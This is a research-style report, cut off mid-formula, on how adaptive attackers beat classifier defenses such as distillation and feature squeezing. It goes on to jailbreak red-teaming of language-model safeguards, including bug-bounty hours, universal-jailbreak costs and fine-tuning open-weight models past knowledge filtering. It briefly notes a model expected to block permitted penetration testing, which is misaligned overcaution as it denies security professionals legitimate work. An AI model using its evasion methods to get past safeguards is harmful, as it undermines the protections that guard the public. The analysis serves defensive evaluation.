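Nearly all the work of breaking distillation was in finding out why the old attacks failed. After that, an attacker only had to divide the logits by the temperature, or take the slopes from the logits directly, and neither adds noticeable work per image. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks, but it was equally slow on ordinary networks, so the defense didn't cause the slowdown. Carlini and Wagner also published the code for their first break, including the code that trains the distilled network, so the next attacker could download both and practise.

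The adapted attack on squeezing took more work to build. Because their software didn't have a median filter, He and colleagues had to write their own. They also tried another way around the rounding, searching over the rounded images themselves. This beat one-bit rounding every time, but with an average distortion of 7.49 instead of 3.86. Xu and colleagues had given them code and details of the defense, which must have saved some work, and later received the attack code in return. Anyone with that code avoids the development work but still has to run a longer search and make a larger change for every image.

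The longer search is a weak deterrent. Xu and colleagues ran their tests on a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card, the GeForce GTX 1080. At 20 seconds each, attacking a thousand digits on that machine would take less than six hours. Photographs might take longer, since the ordinary L2 attack already needed 10.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. If adapting that attack also made it 60 times slower, each image would take about ten minutes, or 35 cents at the two dollars an hour assumed earlier. Nobody has reported the real figure. Better code could also make the search much faster, as Carlini and Wagner sped up their L2 attack 10 to 100 times by running hundreds of searches at once on a graphics card.

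An attacker can avoid the longer search by leaving the squeezers out of it and raising $\kappa$, the lead that the wrong class must have. Sharma and Chen did this with the same number of search steps at every strength, so each run should take about as long as an ordinary attack. On CIFAR-10, raising $\kappa$ from 10 to 50, where the untargeted L2 attack nearly always succeeds, increased the average distortion about fivefold, from 0.274 to 1.416. The attacker can thus save both development work and computing time by accepting a more distorted image. Extra distortion is the only drawback for the attacker that both routes share, so it is the best measure of what squeezing still adds once the attacks are public.

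AI agents may have further reduced the one-off effort of attacking these defenses. The agents Carlini and colleagues tested in 2025 broke exercise-style defenses much more often than defenses in researchers' own code. A tidy implementation of distillation, with four steps and a short fix, seems closer to an exercise than to typical research code. Squeezing may be too, at least for an agent that thinks of raising $\kappa$.

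### Is distillation's extra distortion a real gain?

A supporter of distillation could point out that its CIFAR-10 ratio is about 1.8 or more whether the attack targets the easiest, a random or the hardest wrong class. The Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients, also had to make larger changes. A weaker attack can't easily explain both results.

On MNIST, the evidence for a gain is weak. Carlini and Wagner found that, for 70% of images, their usual search came within 5% of the best result it could have reached with any value of the constant $c$. For 98%, it came within 30%. A 25% rise on a single image could therefore be search error. These errors would mostly cancel in a ratio of averages, unless the search does worse on distilled networks. It might, because Carlini and Wagner chose its loss function by comparing candidates on ordinary networks.

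Whether distillation helps on MNIST also depends on the attack, even between two attacks that both try to change few pixels. The ratio, measured in changed pixels, was 0.81 with the modified saliency map attack, which Carlini and Wagner had tuned for distilled networks, and 1.19 with their later L0 attack. Training temperature also made no difference to the distortion. The MNIST figure is therefore more likely to reflect the attack or the particular networks than a real gain.

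The CIFAR-10 ratio is harder to dismiss, but it has little practical value even if it is real. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values, a distortion of 0.60 changes each value by less than three brightness steps out of 255, compared with about one and a half for the ordinary network. Nobody looking at the picture would notice either change. The attack takes no more time or money, and the larger distortion would hinder only an attacker who must stay within a very tight limit.

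The defense may also reduce accuracy. Carlini and Wagner's ordinary MNIST network was 99.4% accurate and their distilled one 99.1%, or about 90 errors in 10,000 digits instead of 60. This comparison again uses only one pair of networks, so the evidence for the loss is no stronger than the evidence for the gain.

### Is squeezing's extra distortion too small to count?

The distortion needed to beat the full detector on MNIST is 4.76, which He et al. describe as "still very small". That is hard to accept because the median MNIST digit lies less than 9 from a real image of some other digit. The adapted attack therefore moves a typical digit more than half the distance to a different one. A person comparing the altered digit with an ordinary one would probably see that something was wrong.

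A visible change doesn't necessarily make a digit unreadable, though. In their own MNIST tests, Xu and colleagues counted images from the fast gradient sign method, with an average distortion of 5.905, as adversarial examples. They excluded another attack, DeepFool, because its digits were unrecognizable. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is loose, because faint noise over a whole image is easier to read through than a few strongly altered pixels. Still, it suggests that many digits changed by 4.76 would look odd but be readable.

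The ratio of 3.4 may be too high, because a better search might find closer images. Xu and colleagues' tables give another estimate, from a single classifier. For attacks aimed at the next class in the list, the average distortion was 2.866 when the attacker ignored the detector and 4.14 when the attacker adapted to it. For the least likely class, it rose from 3.218 to 4.67. Both ratios are about 1.45. They are probably too low, since the adapted attacks succeeded on only 44% and 24% of images, and Xu and colleagues had set the ordinary attack to produce confident answers, which takes extra distortion. The evidence doesn't show where the real ratio lies between 1.45 and 3.4, but squeezing has some effect on MNIST at either figure.

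Whether this hinders an attacker depends on who sees the image. If a machine reads the amount on a cheque and a clerk also glances at the digits, a few dozen altered pixels could prompt the clerk to look again, so the attacker has a reason to prefer smaller changes. If no one looks at the cheque, the attacker loses nothing by making the digits look strange.

The judgement of He and colleagues is easier to accept on CIFAR-10. Their adversarial images had a distortion of 0.601, again less than three brightness steps per colour value. That is 2.8 times the distortion needed without the defense, but the undefended attack changed each value by only about one step, so the picture still looks normal. Even the cruder method of raising $\kappa$ to 50 needs only about six and a half steps per value. For photographs, squeezing measurably increases the distortion an attack needs but would rarely change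 what an attacker does, while the defender still rejects about one ordinary image in twenty.

### Defenses that read internal features

In tests by He and colleagues, combining three detectors, two of which read internal features, raised the distortion on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18, a ratio of about 1.6. They didn't run the same test on MNIST, and they don't report the search time or how many ordinary images the combined detectors would reject. For single detectors, the ratios in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 tests ranged from 1.3 for the network that read hidden layers to about 5 for dropout, so no one figure represents the whole group. The ratio can't be calculated for language-model defenses such as circuit breakers, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between an ordinary prompt and a jailbreak.

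## Whether to assume an attacker who adapts

The comparison of distillation with squeezing measured how much harder each defense still makes an attack once the attacker has adapted to it. Many attackers may never adapt, and both defenses did far better against attacks that weren't designed to get around them. The value of a partial defense therefore depends on who attacks it, and researchers disagree about which attacker to assume when testing one.

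### Reasons to assume it

Kerckhoffs' principle is that only a cipher's key should have to stay secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed it for military ciphers in 1883. An army can't keep a cipher's design secret for long, because the enemy captures equipment and people talk. It can replace a key quickly, but replacing the design takes much longer.

The same reasoning applies to classifier defenses, which their inventors usually publish. A company could hide which published defense it uses, but the attacker would have only a short list to try.

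Attackers also share their work, so the number of people skilled enough to adapt an attack is a poor guide to how many adapted attacks a defender will eventually face.

Defenders can't easily tell who is attacking them either. A company's records show the attacks it caught, but a successful adversarial example looks like any other input the classifier accepted. If the records contain only crude attacks, the company may have no skilled attackers, or it may be missing them. Attackers can also improve during the years a defense is in use, and Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

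These are good reasons to run an adaptive test, but weaker reasons to rely on it alone. Cryptographers can insist on Kerckhoffs' principle because some ciphers meet it. Very few defenses for image classifiers pass an adaptive test, and the main one that does, adversarial training, reduces accuracy on ordinary images. A company that can't accept that loss can't use a pass-or-fail test to choose among the other defenses, because they all fail it.

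### What attackers of deployed systems do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case against the usual assumptions. The team, which included staff from Meta and the security company Norton, first searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures. They found two reports when they searched for "evasion" and six when they searched for "adversarial machine learning".

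They then studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most common targets, and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks were simple. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20, and some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used such methods against text-recognition software for decades.

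Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers prefer these low-effort methods to gradients, but admit that they can't be certain, since only the attacker knows how a page was made. In a 2023 talk on the paper, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The study is also limited because it covered only pages that left the detector unsure. If an attacker fools the detector completely, the detector confidently classifies the page as harmless and no analyst sees it. The strongest attacks on distillation and squeezing produced this kind of confident error. The study is therefore good evidence about common attackers but poor evidence about the most skilled ones.

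The paper's account of Facebook's spam defenses suggests another reason gradient attacks may be rare. Facebook checks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and only then classifies the content. The first check stops attackers who send many queries in a short time. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible, and the same post may get different responses on different occasions. An attack that fools the content classifier is useless if Facebook has already blocked the account.

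Skilled attackers may also have easier options. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no common sign to give them away, rather than finding the adversarial example. He also asks why a company should prioritize adversarial examples when so many simpler attacks already get through.

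*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, supports both sides. It found that all six kinds of attack it considered could apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assume the attacker has information that is seldom available in practice.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect network intrusions, still cites the 2022 study for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. The phishing data predate AI agents that can write attacks on defenses, as agents did in *AutoAdvExBench* and *Claudini*. Neither paper shows that criminals use such agents, and both gave the agents far more access than a phisher has. But they weaken the argument that adapting takes too much expertise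 for ordinary attackers.

### Knowledge, access and time

An attacker who doesn't compute gradients may still adapt. The phishers who blurred logos had presumably guessed that detectors look for logos. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tailors a malicious file to the detector by trying random changes, keeping the one that works best, and repeating.

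The usual adaptive test gives the attacker knowledge of the defense, access to the model's parameters and plenty of time. Real attackers may have only one or two of these advantages.

How a defense works is the hardest of these to hide, for the reasons Kerckhoffs gave. A company can keep the parameters secret if the model stays on its own servers, but attackers can extract them if the model is put into a product. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues warn of this in *PubDef* (2023) and cite a study of how to crack Google's filter for phishing pages. Parameters are also a poor substitute for a secret key, because replacing them means retraining the model, and many adversarial examples for the old model may also fool the new one.

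In *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin show how an attacker can adapt to a defense without seeing the classifier's parameters. Their attacker uses the defended classifier to relabel some of its training images, then trains a substitute on the new labels, so the substitute also copies the effect of the defense. Of the nine defenses they tested, seven improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

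A contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed shows how time matters. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. They couldn't inspect the detectors, which returned only a probability that each page was phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners needed 320 queries, the third-placed team 608 and the fourth 9,982.

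The winners' attack used the fewest queries. But they were a team of two who finished on the last day, day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team probably automated its search and put in little human effort. The winners had deliberately waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their work, but the number of queries is clearly a poor measure of the labour involved. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, similarly argue that evaluations of black-box attacks should count how long an attack runs on the attacker's own machine, and find that some attacks could then reach notably higher success rates.

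The attackers in these studies differ as follows:

| Attacker | Knows how the defense works | Sees the parameters | Time and skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static attacker in Xu and colleagues' first tests of squeezing | No | Yes | Runs existing attacks |
| Mahmood and colleagues' attacker | Learns its behaviour from its answers | No | Enough to train a substitute |
| Leading teams in the phishing contest | No | No | Up to six weeks, with expert knowledge of web pages |
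| Sitawarin and colleagues' attacker | Yes | No | Can run known attacks but not train a model |
| Athalye and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Enough to design a new attack |

The second, third and fourth of these attackers are all "black-box", but that label hides most of what matters. A defender who wants to know whether a test applies should ask about each advantage separately.

### Whether small distortions match a real motive

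Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to a different assumption, that the attacker starts from a given image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make changes people can't detect, and found no compelling example.

In the cases Gilmer and colleagues did find, attackers had much more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognizes the broadcast, but viewers will put up with cropping or a wide border because they want to see the match. A malware author can choose which malicious program to start from and rewrite the code in any way that keeps it working. Researchers often motivate their work with a stop sign altered to confuse self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could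 knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

This is a strong objection to most of the tests in this report, static and adaptive, because nearly all of them limit or minimize distortion. But it is no reason to expect that attackers won't adapt. Someone free to crop, rewrite or start again has more ways around a defense than the attacker in an ordinary adaptive test. That test may therefore be too harsh on the defense in letting the attacker see the parameters, and too lenient in ruling out large changes.

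Gilmer and colleagues see a use for defenses that a determined attacker can beat. When attackers have little to gain, companies often deploy malware classifiers that they know can be fooled. An imperfect classifier may also be worth having if it relies on features that are hard for malware authors to change.

### A defense built for a weaker attacker

Sitawarin and colleagues designed a defense against an attacker who can download public models but can't see the target's parameters, train a model or send many queries. They argue that such attacks are the easiest to carry out, and that a company can restrict queries and protect its parameters by other means.

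With a fixed set of public models and known attacks, the attacker has a limited number of options, so the problem resembles a game. With four public models and one attack method, the defender could train four networks, each against attacks from one of the models, and choose among them at random. If both sides chose their probabilities optimally, the defender would be right 73% of the time. A single network trained against attacks from all four models did better, with at least 90.4% accuracy against each.

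PubDef is a network trained in this second way, on attacks from three or four public models chosen to be as different as possible. For the test, Sitawarin and colleagues combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods and, assuming that the attacker knows the defender's strategy, reported the most damaging combination:

| Network | Images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under the best transfer attack |
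|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| PubDef | CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| Undefended | ImageNet | 80.4% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | ImageNet | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | ImageNet | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef was much more robust than adversarial training against these attacks, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. A white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 0%, so anyone who ran only that test would have judged it a complete failure.

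PubDef's accuracy under attack depends on the other protections used with it. On CIFAR-10, a standard attack with 1,000 queries cut its accuracy to 8.8%. Adding random noise to the input raised accuracy under attack to 79.8%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 96.1% to 88.9%. Both figures under attack seem to come from the same attack, and an attacker who knew about the noise could try averaging it out, which would take more queries.

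The weakest assumption is that the attacker can't train a model. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have no suitable training images, or that training may take more expertise and computing than the attack is worth. They accept that a well-funded attacker could train one. AI tools that write code reduce the expertise needed, though they don't supply the images. Mahmood and colleagues' method also needs images, but uses the target to label them. PubDef therefore suits a service, such as an identity check, that blocks repeated queries and handles data outsiders can't easily collect.

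### How the mix of attackers changes the result

Let $a$ be the share of attacks that come from people who adapt, $s$ the success rate of static attacks and $d$ the success rate of adaptive ones. The overall success rate is

$$(1 - a)\,s + a\,d$$

Suppose that, against defense A, 2% of static attacks succeed and all adaptive ones do. Defense B is weaker against static attacks, of which 20% succeed, but stops half of the adaptive ones. With these invented figures, the overall success rates are:

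| Share of attacks that are adaptive | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20% |
| One in ten | 11.8% | 23% |
| Three in ten | 31.4% | 29% |
| Six in ten | 60.8% | 38% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

Defense A is the better choice when fewer than about 26% of attacks are adaptive. The defender can't decide which defense to install from either test alone, because a purely static test would favour A whatever the share of adaptive attacks, and a purely adaptive one would favour B.

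When one attack in ten is adaptive, defense A stops 88% of attacks, which may make it worth using. But adaptive attacks make up 85% of those that succeed, so improving the defense against static attackers would achieve little. Even stopping all static attacks would lower the overall success rate of attacks only from 11.8% to 10%.

The adaptive share must be a share of attacks rather than attackers, because people who adapt may attack more often. If one attacker in ten adapts and makes ten times as many attempts as each of the others, more than half of the attempts are adaptive, and defense A lets through about 54% of all attempts.

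An overall rate is also the wrong measure if a single successful attack does all the damage, for example by letting someone copy a secret file. Against 20 independent static attempts, defense A has a 33% chance of letting at least one through. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being adaptive, that rises to 92%. A defender in this position should plan for the adaptive attacker even if most attackers are crude. An overall rate is more suitable for a spam filter, because each extra message that gets through does only a little more harm.

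The mix of attackers can also change. If ten attackers in a hundred can beat defense A and one of them releases a script that 50 of the others use, the success rate rises from 11.8% to 60.8% without any change to the defense. Attackers who fail may also give up, or start to adapt if they have enough targets to make it worthwhile. Counts of past attacks are therefore an unreliable guide to the future mix, especially if those attacks happened before the defense existed.

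### Reporting both results

Testers can't know the mix each reader will face, but they can report $s$ and $d$ separately. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) does this for an unusual attack on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. If two cloud customers share a chip, one may be able to learn about the other's data from tiny changes in the chip's voltage. Cloud providers currently give each chip to one customer at a time, so the threat is still mostly a future one.

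The voltage shows how many ones are in the binary form of each pixel value. The count is seven for 127 (01111111) and one for 128 (10000000). Etim and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize an image from these counts alone. Here the attacker wants a correct classification, and the defender wants to prevent it.

Their defense replaces every pixel value with another one from a fixed table, at most 30, 60 or 90 brightness steps away. The static attacker uses a classifier trained on undefended images. The adaptive attacker trains it further on defended images, which is possible because anyone can reconstruct the table. At the 90-step setting, the results on ImageNet were:

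| Network | Static attacker's accuracy | Adaptive attacker's accuracy | Defender's own accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 52.9% | 54.7% | 72.4% → 2.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 58.8% | 62.0% | 79.3% → 5.8% |
| MobileNet V3 | 48.4% | 54.1% | 74.1% → 14.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 45.5% | 56.5% | 79.7% → 23.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 66.6% | 71.5% | 84.1% → 49.8% |

Etim and colleagues say that an attacker who retrains largely defeats the defense. That seems too strong for VGG-19, where the defense cut the attacker's accuracy by 10.7 points from 63.6% and retraining recovered only 1.8 of them. A better reason to reject the defense is that it hurts its owner far more than it hurts either attacker, as the last column shows. Because the static and adaptive results are close, the mix of attackers hardly matters here. Against ViT-L/16, the attackers' average accuracy would be 46.6% if a tenth of them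 adapted and 52.1% if six in ten did.

Testers need both figures to check their own work, as the results at 30 steps show. Retraining lowered the VGG-19 attacker's accuracy from 60.6% to 57.4%. A real attacker would keep the old classifier, so the adaptive figure should be at least 60.6%. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion", meaning that a defense appears to do better against a stronger attacker, and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. The likely cause is that Etim and colleagues retrained for only three passes through the data. The adaptive figures at 90 steps may be too low for the same reason.

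### Who moves last

In most of these tests, the defender chooses a defense first and the attacker responds. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the order matters a great deal. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of the particular kind of input that method produces and train a model to recognize them. Several of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 might have been useful in that situation. They failed because the attacker could study the finished detector and then change the attack.

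Some defenders can't update a defense after they deploy it. Suppose someone alters their photographs before posting them, so that face-recognition software can't match them to other pictures. The "attacker" here is whoever runs the software. Once the attacker has copied the photographs, the owner can't improve the alteration on those copies, but the software can keep improving for years. If each year's new software had a 20% chance of defeating the alteration, the chance that it still worked after five years would be $0.8^5$, or 33%. When the alteration fails, it fails for every stored photograph at once. A test against today's software, even an adaptive one, is therefore weak evidence about whether the photographs will stay protected.

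An online service is in a much better position because it can replace a broken defense. Suppose attackers need 20 days to adapt after each change, and the service needs another five to notice the new attack and respond. The service is then exposed for five days in every 25, or 20% of the time, provided each change forces attackers to start again. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) similarly argues that attacks on intrusion detectors are especially impractical when the models keep changing.

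If AI tools cut the attackers' time from 20 days to two, the same service would be exposed for five days in every seven, or 71% of the time. To get back to 20%, it would have to respond within half a day. Defenders can use AI tools too, but a service that needs a week to approve any change gains little from writing the change faster.

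## Attack cost as evidence about deployed language models

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can see every prompt, close accounts and replace a defense that fails, but it can't offer a defense that always works. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they had examined. Developers and testers have therefore started to report how much time or money an attack took, and some researchers propose using these figures to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

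### Universal jailbreaks

One harmful answer may be of little use to an attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), focuses mainly on an untrained person who wants to carry out a long technical process, such as making a chemical weapon. That person needs detailed answers at almost every step and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The paper therefore defines a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and draws out detailed, harmful answers.

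This definition suits untrained attackers, but a specialist who is missing one step needs only one answer, and may get it from a system that stops every universal jailbreak.

### The classifiers of 2025

Anthropic's safeguard adds two classifiers to the model it protects. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop the answer partway. Both are language models trained on examples that another model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content.

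The team recruited attackers through HackerOne, which runs reward programs for finding security flaws. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of an unguarded model's answers. The participants had a description of the system's design, and most could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed.

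Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate with the hours participants said they had worked, so it may be too high. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, though nine contained answers to more than six. No report contained answers to more than five questions with the full detail.

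One report seemed to succeed, but the team traced its success to a fault in the software around the classifiers and didn't count it. Excluding it is fair in a test of the classifiers, though a real attacker would have kept the answers.

The system that these people attacked also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical. The team then built a lighter version and tested it automatically on prepared jailbreaks about chemical weapons:

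| | Version that people attacked | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Test | About 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | Automated, with prepared jailbreaks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success 86% without the classifiers, under 5% with them |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers |
| Added computing | No figure | 23.7% |

The thousands of hours and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems, and the later system was tested only against something close to a static attack.

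Sharma and colleagues also estimate how much partial success helps an attacker. They assume the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all steps of a ten-step process is then $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. They call the model illustrative because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. The questions in their own test were not equally hard, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest and only four answered the hardest. The steps are also not independent under a universal jailbreak, because the same method works on nearly all of them.

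### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, also from Anthropic, that needs less compute. A probe on the model's internal features checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. The team ran reward programs on this system and three earlier designs, using eight questions. A finding counted as high-risk if one attack method got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

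| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Added computing (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

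The reduction in computing is large, but the improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but the two designs just before the final one had slightly lower refusal rates than it does.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, and its one high-risk finding took 30 hours to discover. Cunningham and colleagues call this system the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to establish that. If it were only as strong as the two-classifier design, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk findings on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even a system as weak as the previous generation would have a 12% chance of doing as well. These percentages assume the attempts were independent, and the team also changed the questions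 and payments between programs.

Finding no universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If such participants found one every 580 hours on average, they would have a 5% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. Skilled outsiders may be faster. Participants in the reward program found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier design, but experts outside the program found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

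Hours also don't measure how much a jailbreak degrades the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the previous generation. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. This loss is part of the attack cost, much as distortion is with images. The gap between the scores suggests that attackers could find methods that degrade answers less.

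### Expert hours and dollar prices

The UK institute measures how long its own experts take to jailbreak a model. It tested two leading models, released six months apart, for biological misuse. On one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak that was already public, while jailbreaking the other took more than seven hours and required a new method.

That is about 40 times as much effort, but the comparison covers only two models, and safeguards elsewhere have improved less. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, the speaker says one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. More capable models don't automatically resist attacks better. In data from a public attack contest, the institute found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in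 robustness.

Some of the 2026 figures concern hacking. The institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, can include how much effort an attack took as well as whether it worked. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of the GPT-5.6 card, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before release, some within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI fixed the attacks it knew about, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

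The research organization FAR.AI reports attack costs in dollars in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It attacked four models under the same conditions, trying to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated 14,000 dollars, but jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under 300 dollars each.

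FAR.AI's figure of 14,000 dollars for GPT-5.6 is hard to reconcile with the institute's results, because a few hours of an expert's time cost far less. OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference, and the two groups also used different people and attacks. The figure applies to the attacks FAR.AI tried, and a better attack could be cheaper.

The research organization GovAI writes in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. It asks developers to report, for each major way they offer a model, how easily attackers can get past the safeguards and how often harmless prompts trigger them.

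False positives matter because a low average rate can hide a heavy burden on a few users. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a client's systems with permission, until the company can better limit access to known good actors. Independent figures also depend on developers' cooperation. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

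### The cost of retraining an open-weight model

The hours an attacker needs to find a prompt that gets past the safeguards are weak evidence of how hard an open-weight model is to misuse, because anyone can download its parameters. Users can switch off any added classifier, and the developer can't ban their accounts or fix copies they have already downloaded. The UK institute notes that basic techniques can also cheaply remove the refusals trained into the model.

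A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tries this by filtering the text used in the first and longest stage of training. The attacker then has to add the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on chosen texts. Testers can measure the attacker's effort by how many training steps and how much text it takes before the model has the ability. Each step adjusts the model's parameters once, using a small batch of texts.

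The number of fine-tuning steps alone is a poor guide to the price of an attack. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a model of seven billion parameters for 1,000 steps, using 16 texts of 2,000 tokens in each step, for a total of 32 million tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. A chip that performs $10^{14}$ useful operations a second would finish in under four hours, for less than eight dollars at the two dollars an hour assumed earlier. Ten times as many steps would cost about 75 dollars. If the filtering is a serious obstacle, the difficulty has to come from finding suitable text and knowing how to use it.

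A token count can also overstate the work of collecting text. *Deep Ignorance* includes prompts that make a language model rewrite a scientific document as a lecture or an exam, so one source can yield several training texts.

Once one attacker has paid to retrain the model, others can download the result. A test should therefore report the cost of the cheapest successful retraining, not the average. The UK institute sees early evidence that removing harmful data can work, but considers it unclear how precise and effective the method is in practice.

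Open models also limit what a safeguard on a closed model can achieve. The institute cites outside estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. If an open model with the same dangerous ability appears after six months, an attacker can use it instead of trying to get past the closed model's safeguards.

### From hours to expected harm

A measurement of how much effort an attack takes supports a decision to release a model only if someone connects that effort to harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out a five-step process. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and who might attempt it, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether all this is enough. The institute recommends that outsiders gather or review the evidence.

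The last step can take the form of a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The developer of a weak model can argue that it is incapable of serious harm, but once a model has dangerous abilities, the argument has to rest on the safeguards.

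Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such an argument for a hypothetical developer:

1. Experts on the threat write harmful requests that represent the path to harm.
2. Hired attackers, called a red team, try to get the requests answered. The developer plots each member's answered requests against the hours spent.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer adds this time whenever the system would have banned an attacker.
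4. The developer combines the curves into an estimate of the time an attacker needs to get any number of requests past the safeguards.
5. A model turns this estimate into expected harm, which the developer compares with a limit set in advance.
6. The red team keeps working after release. If the estimate approaches the limit, the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a fixed time, one month in the example.

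The expected harm per year is

$$R = a\,D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from one success, $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$, and $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer calculates $R$ with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the case without an assistant contains the success curve for an unguarded one, which must be a misprint.)

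Safeguards affect the result by slowing attackers down. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests per week with an unguarded assistant, and getting $r$ requests past the safeguards takes an extra time $E(r)$, then

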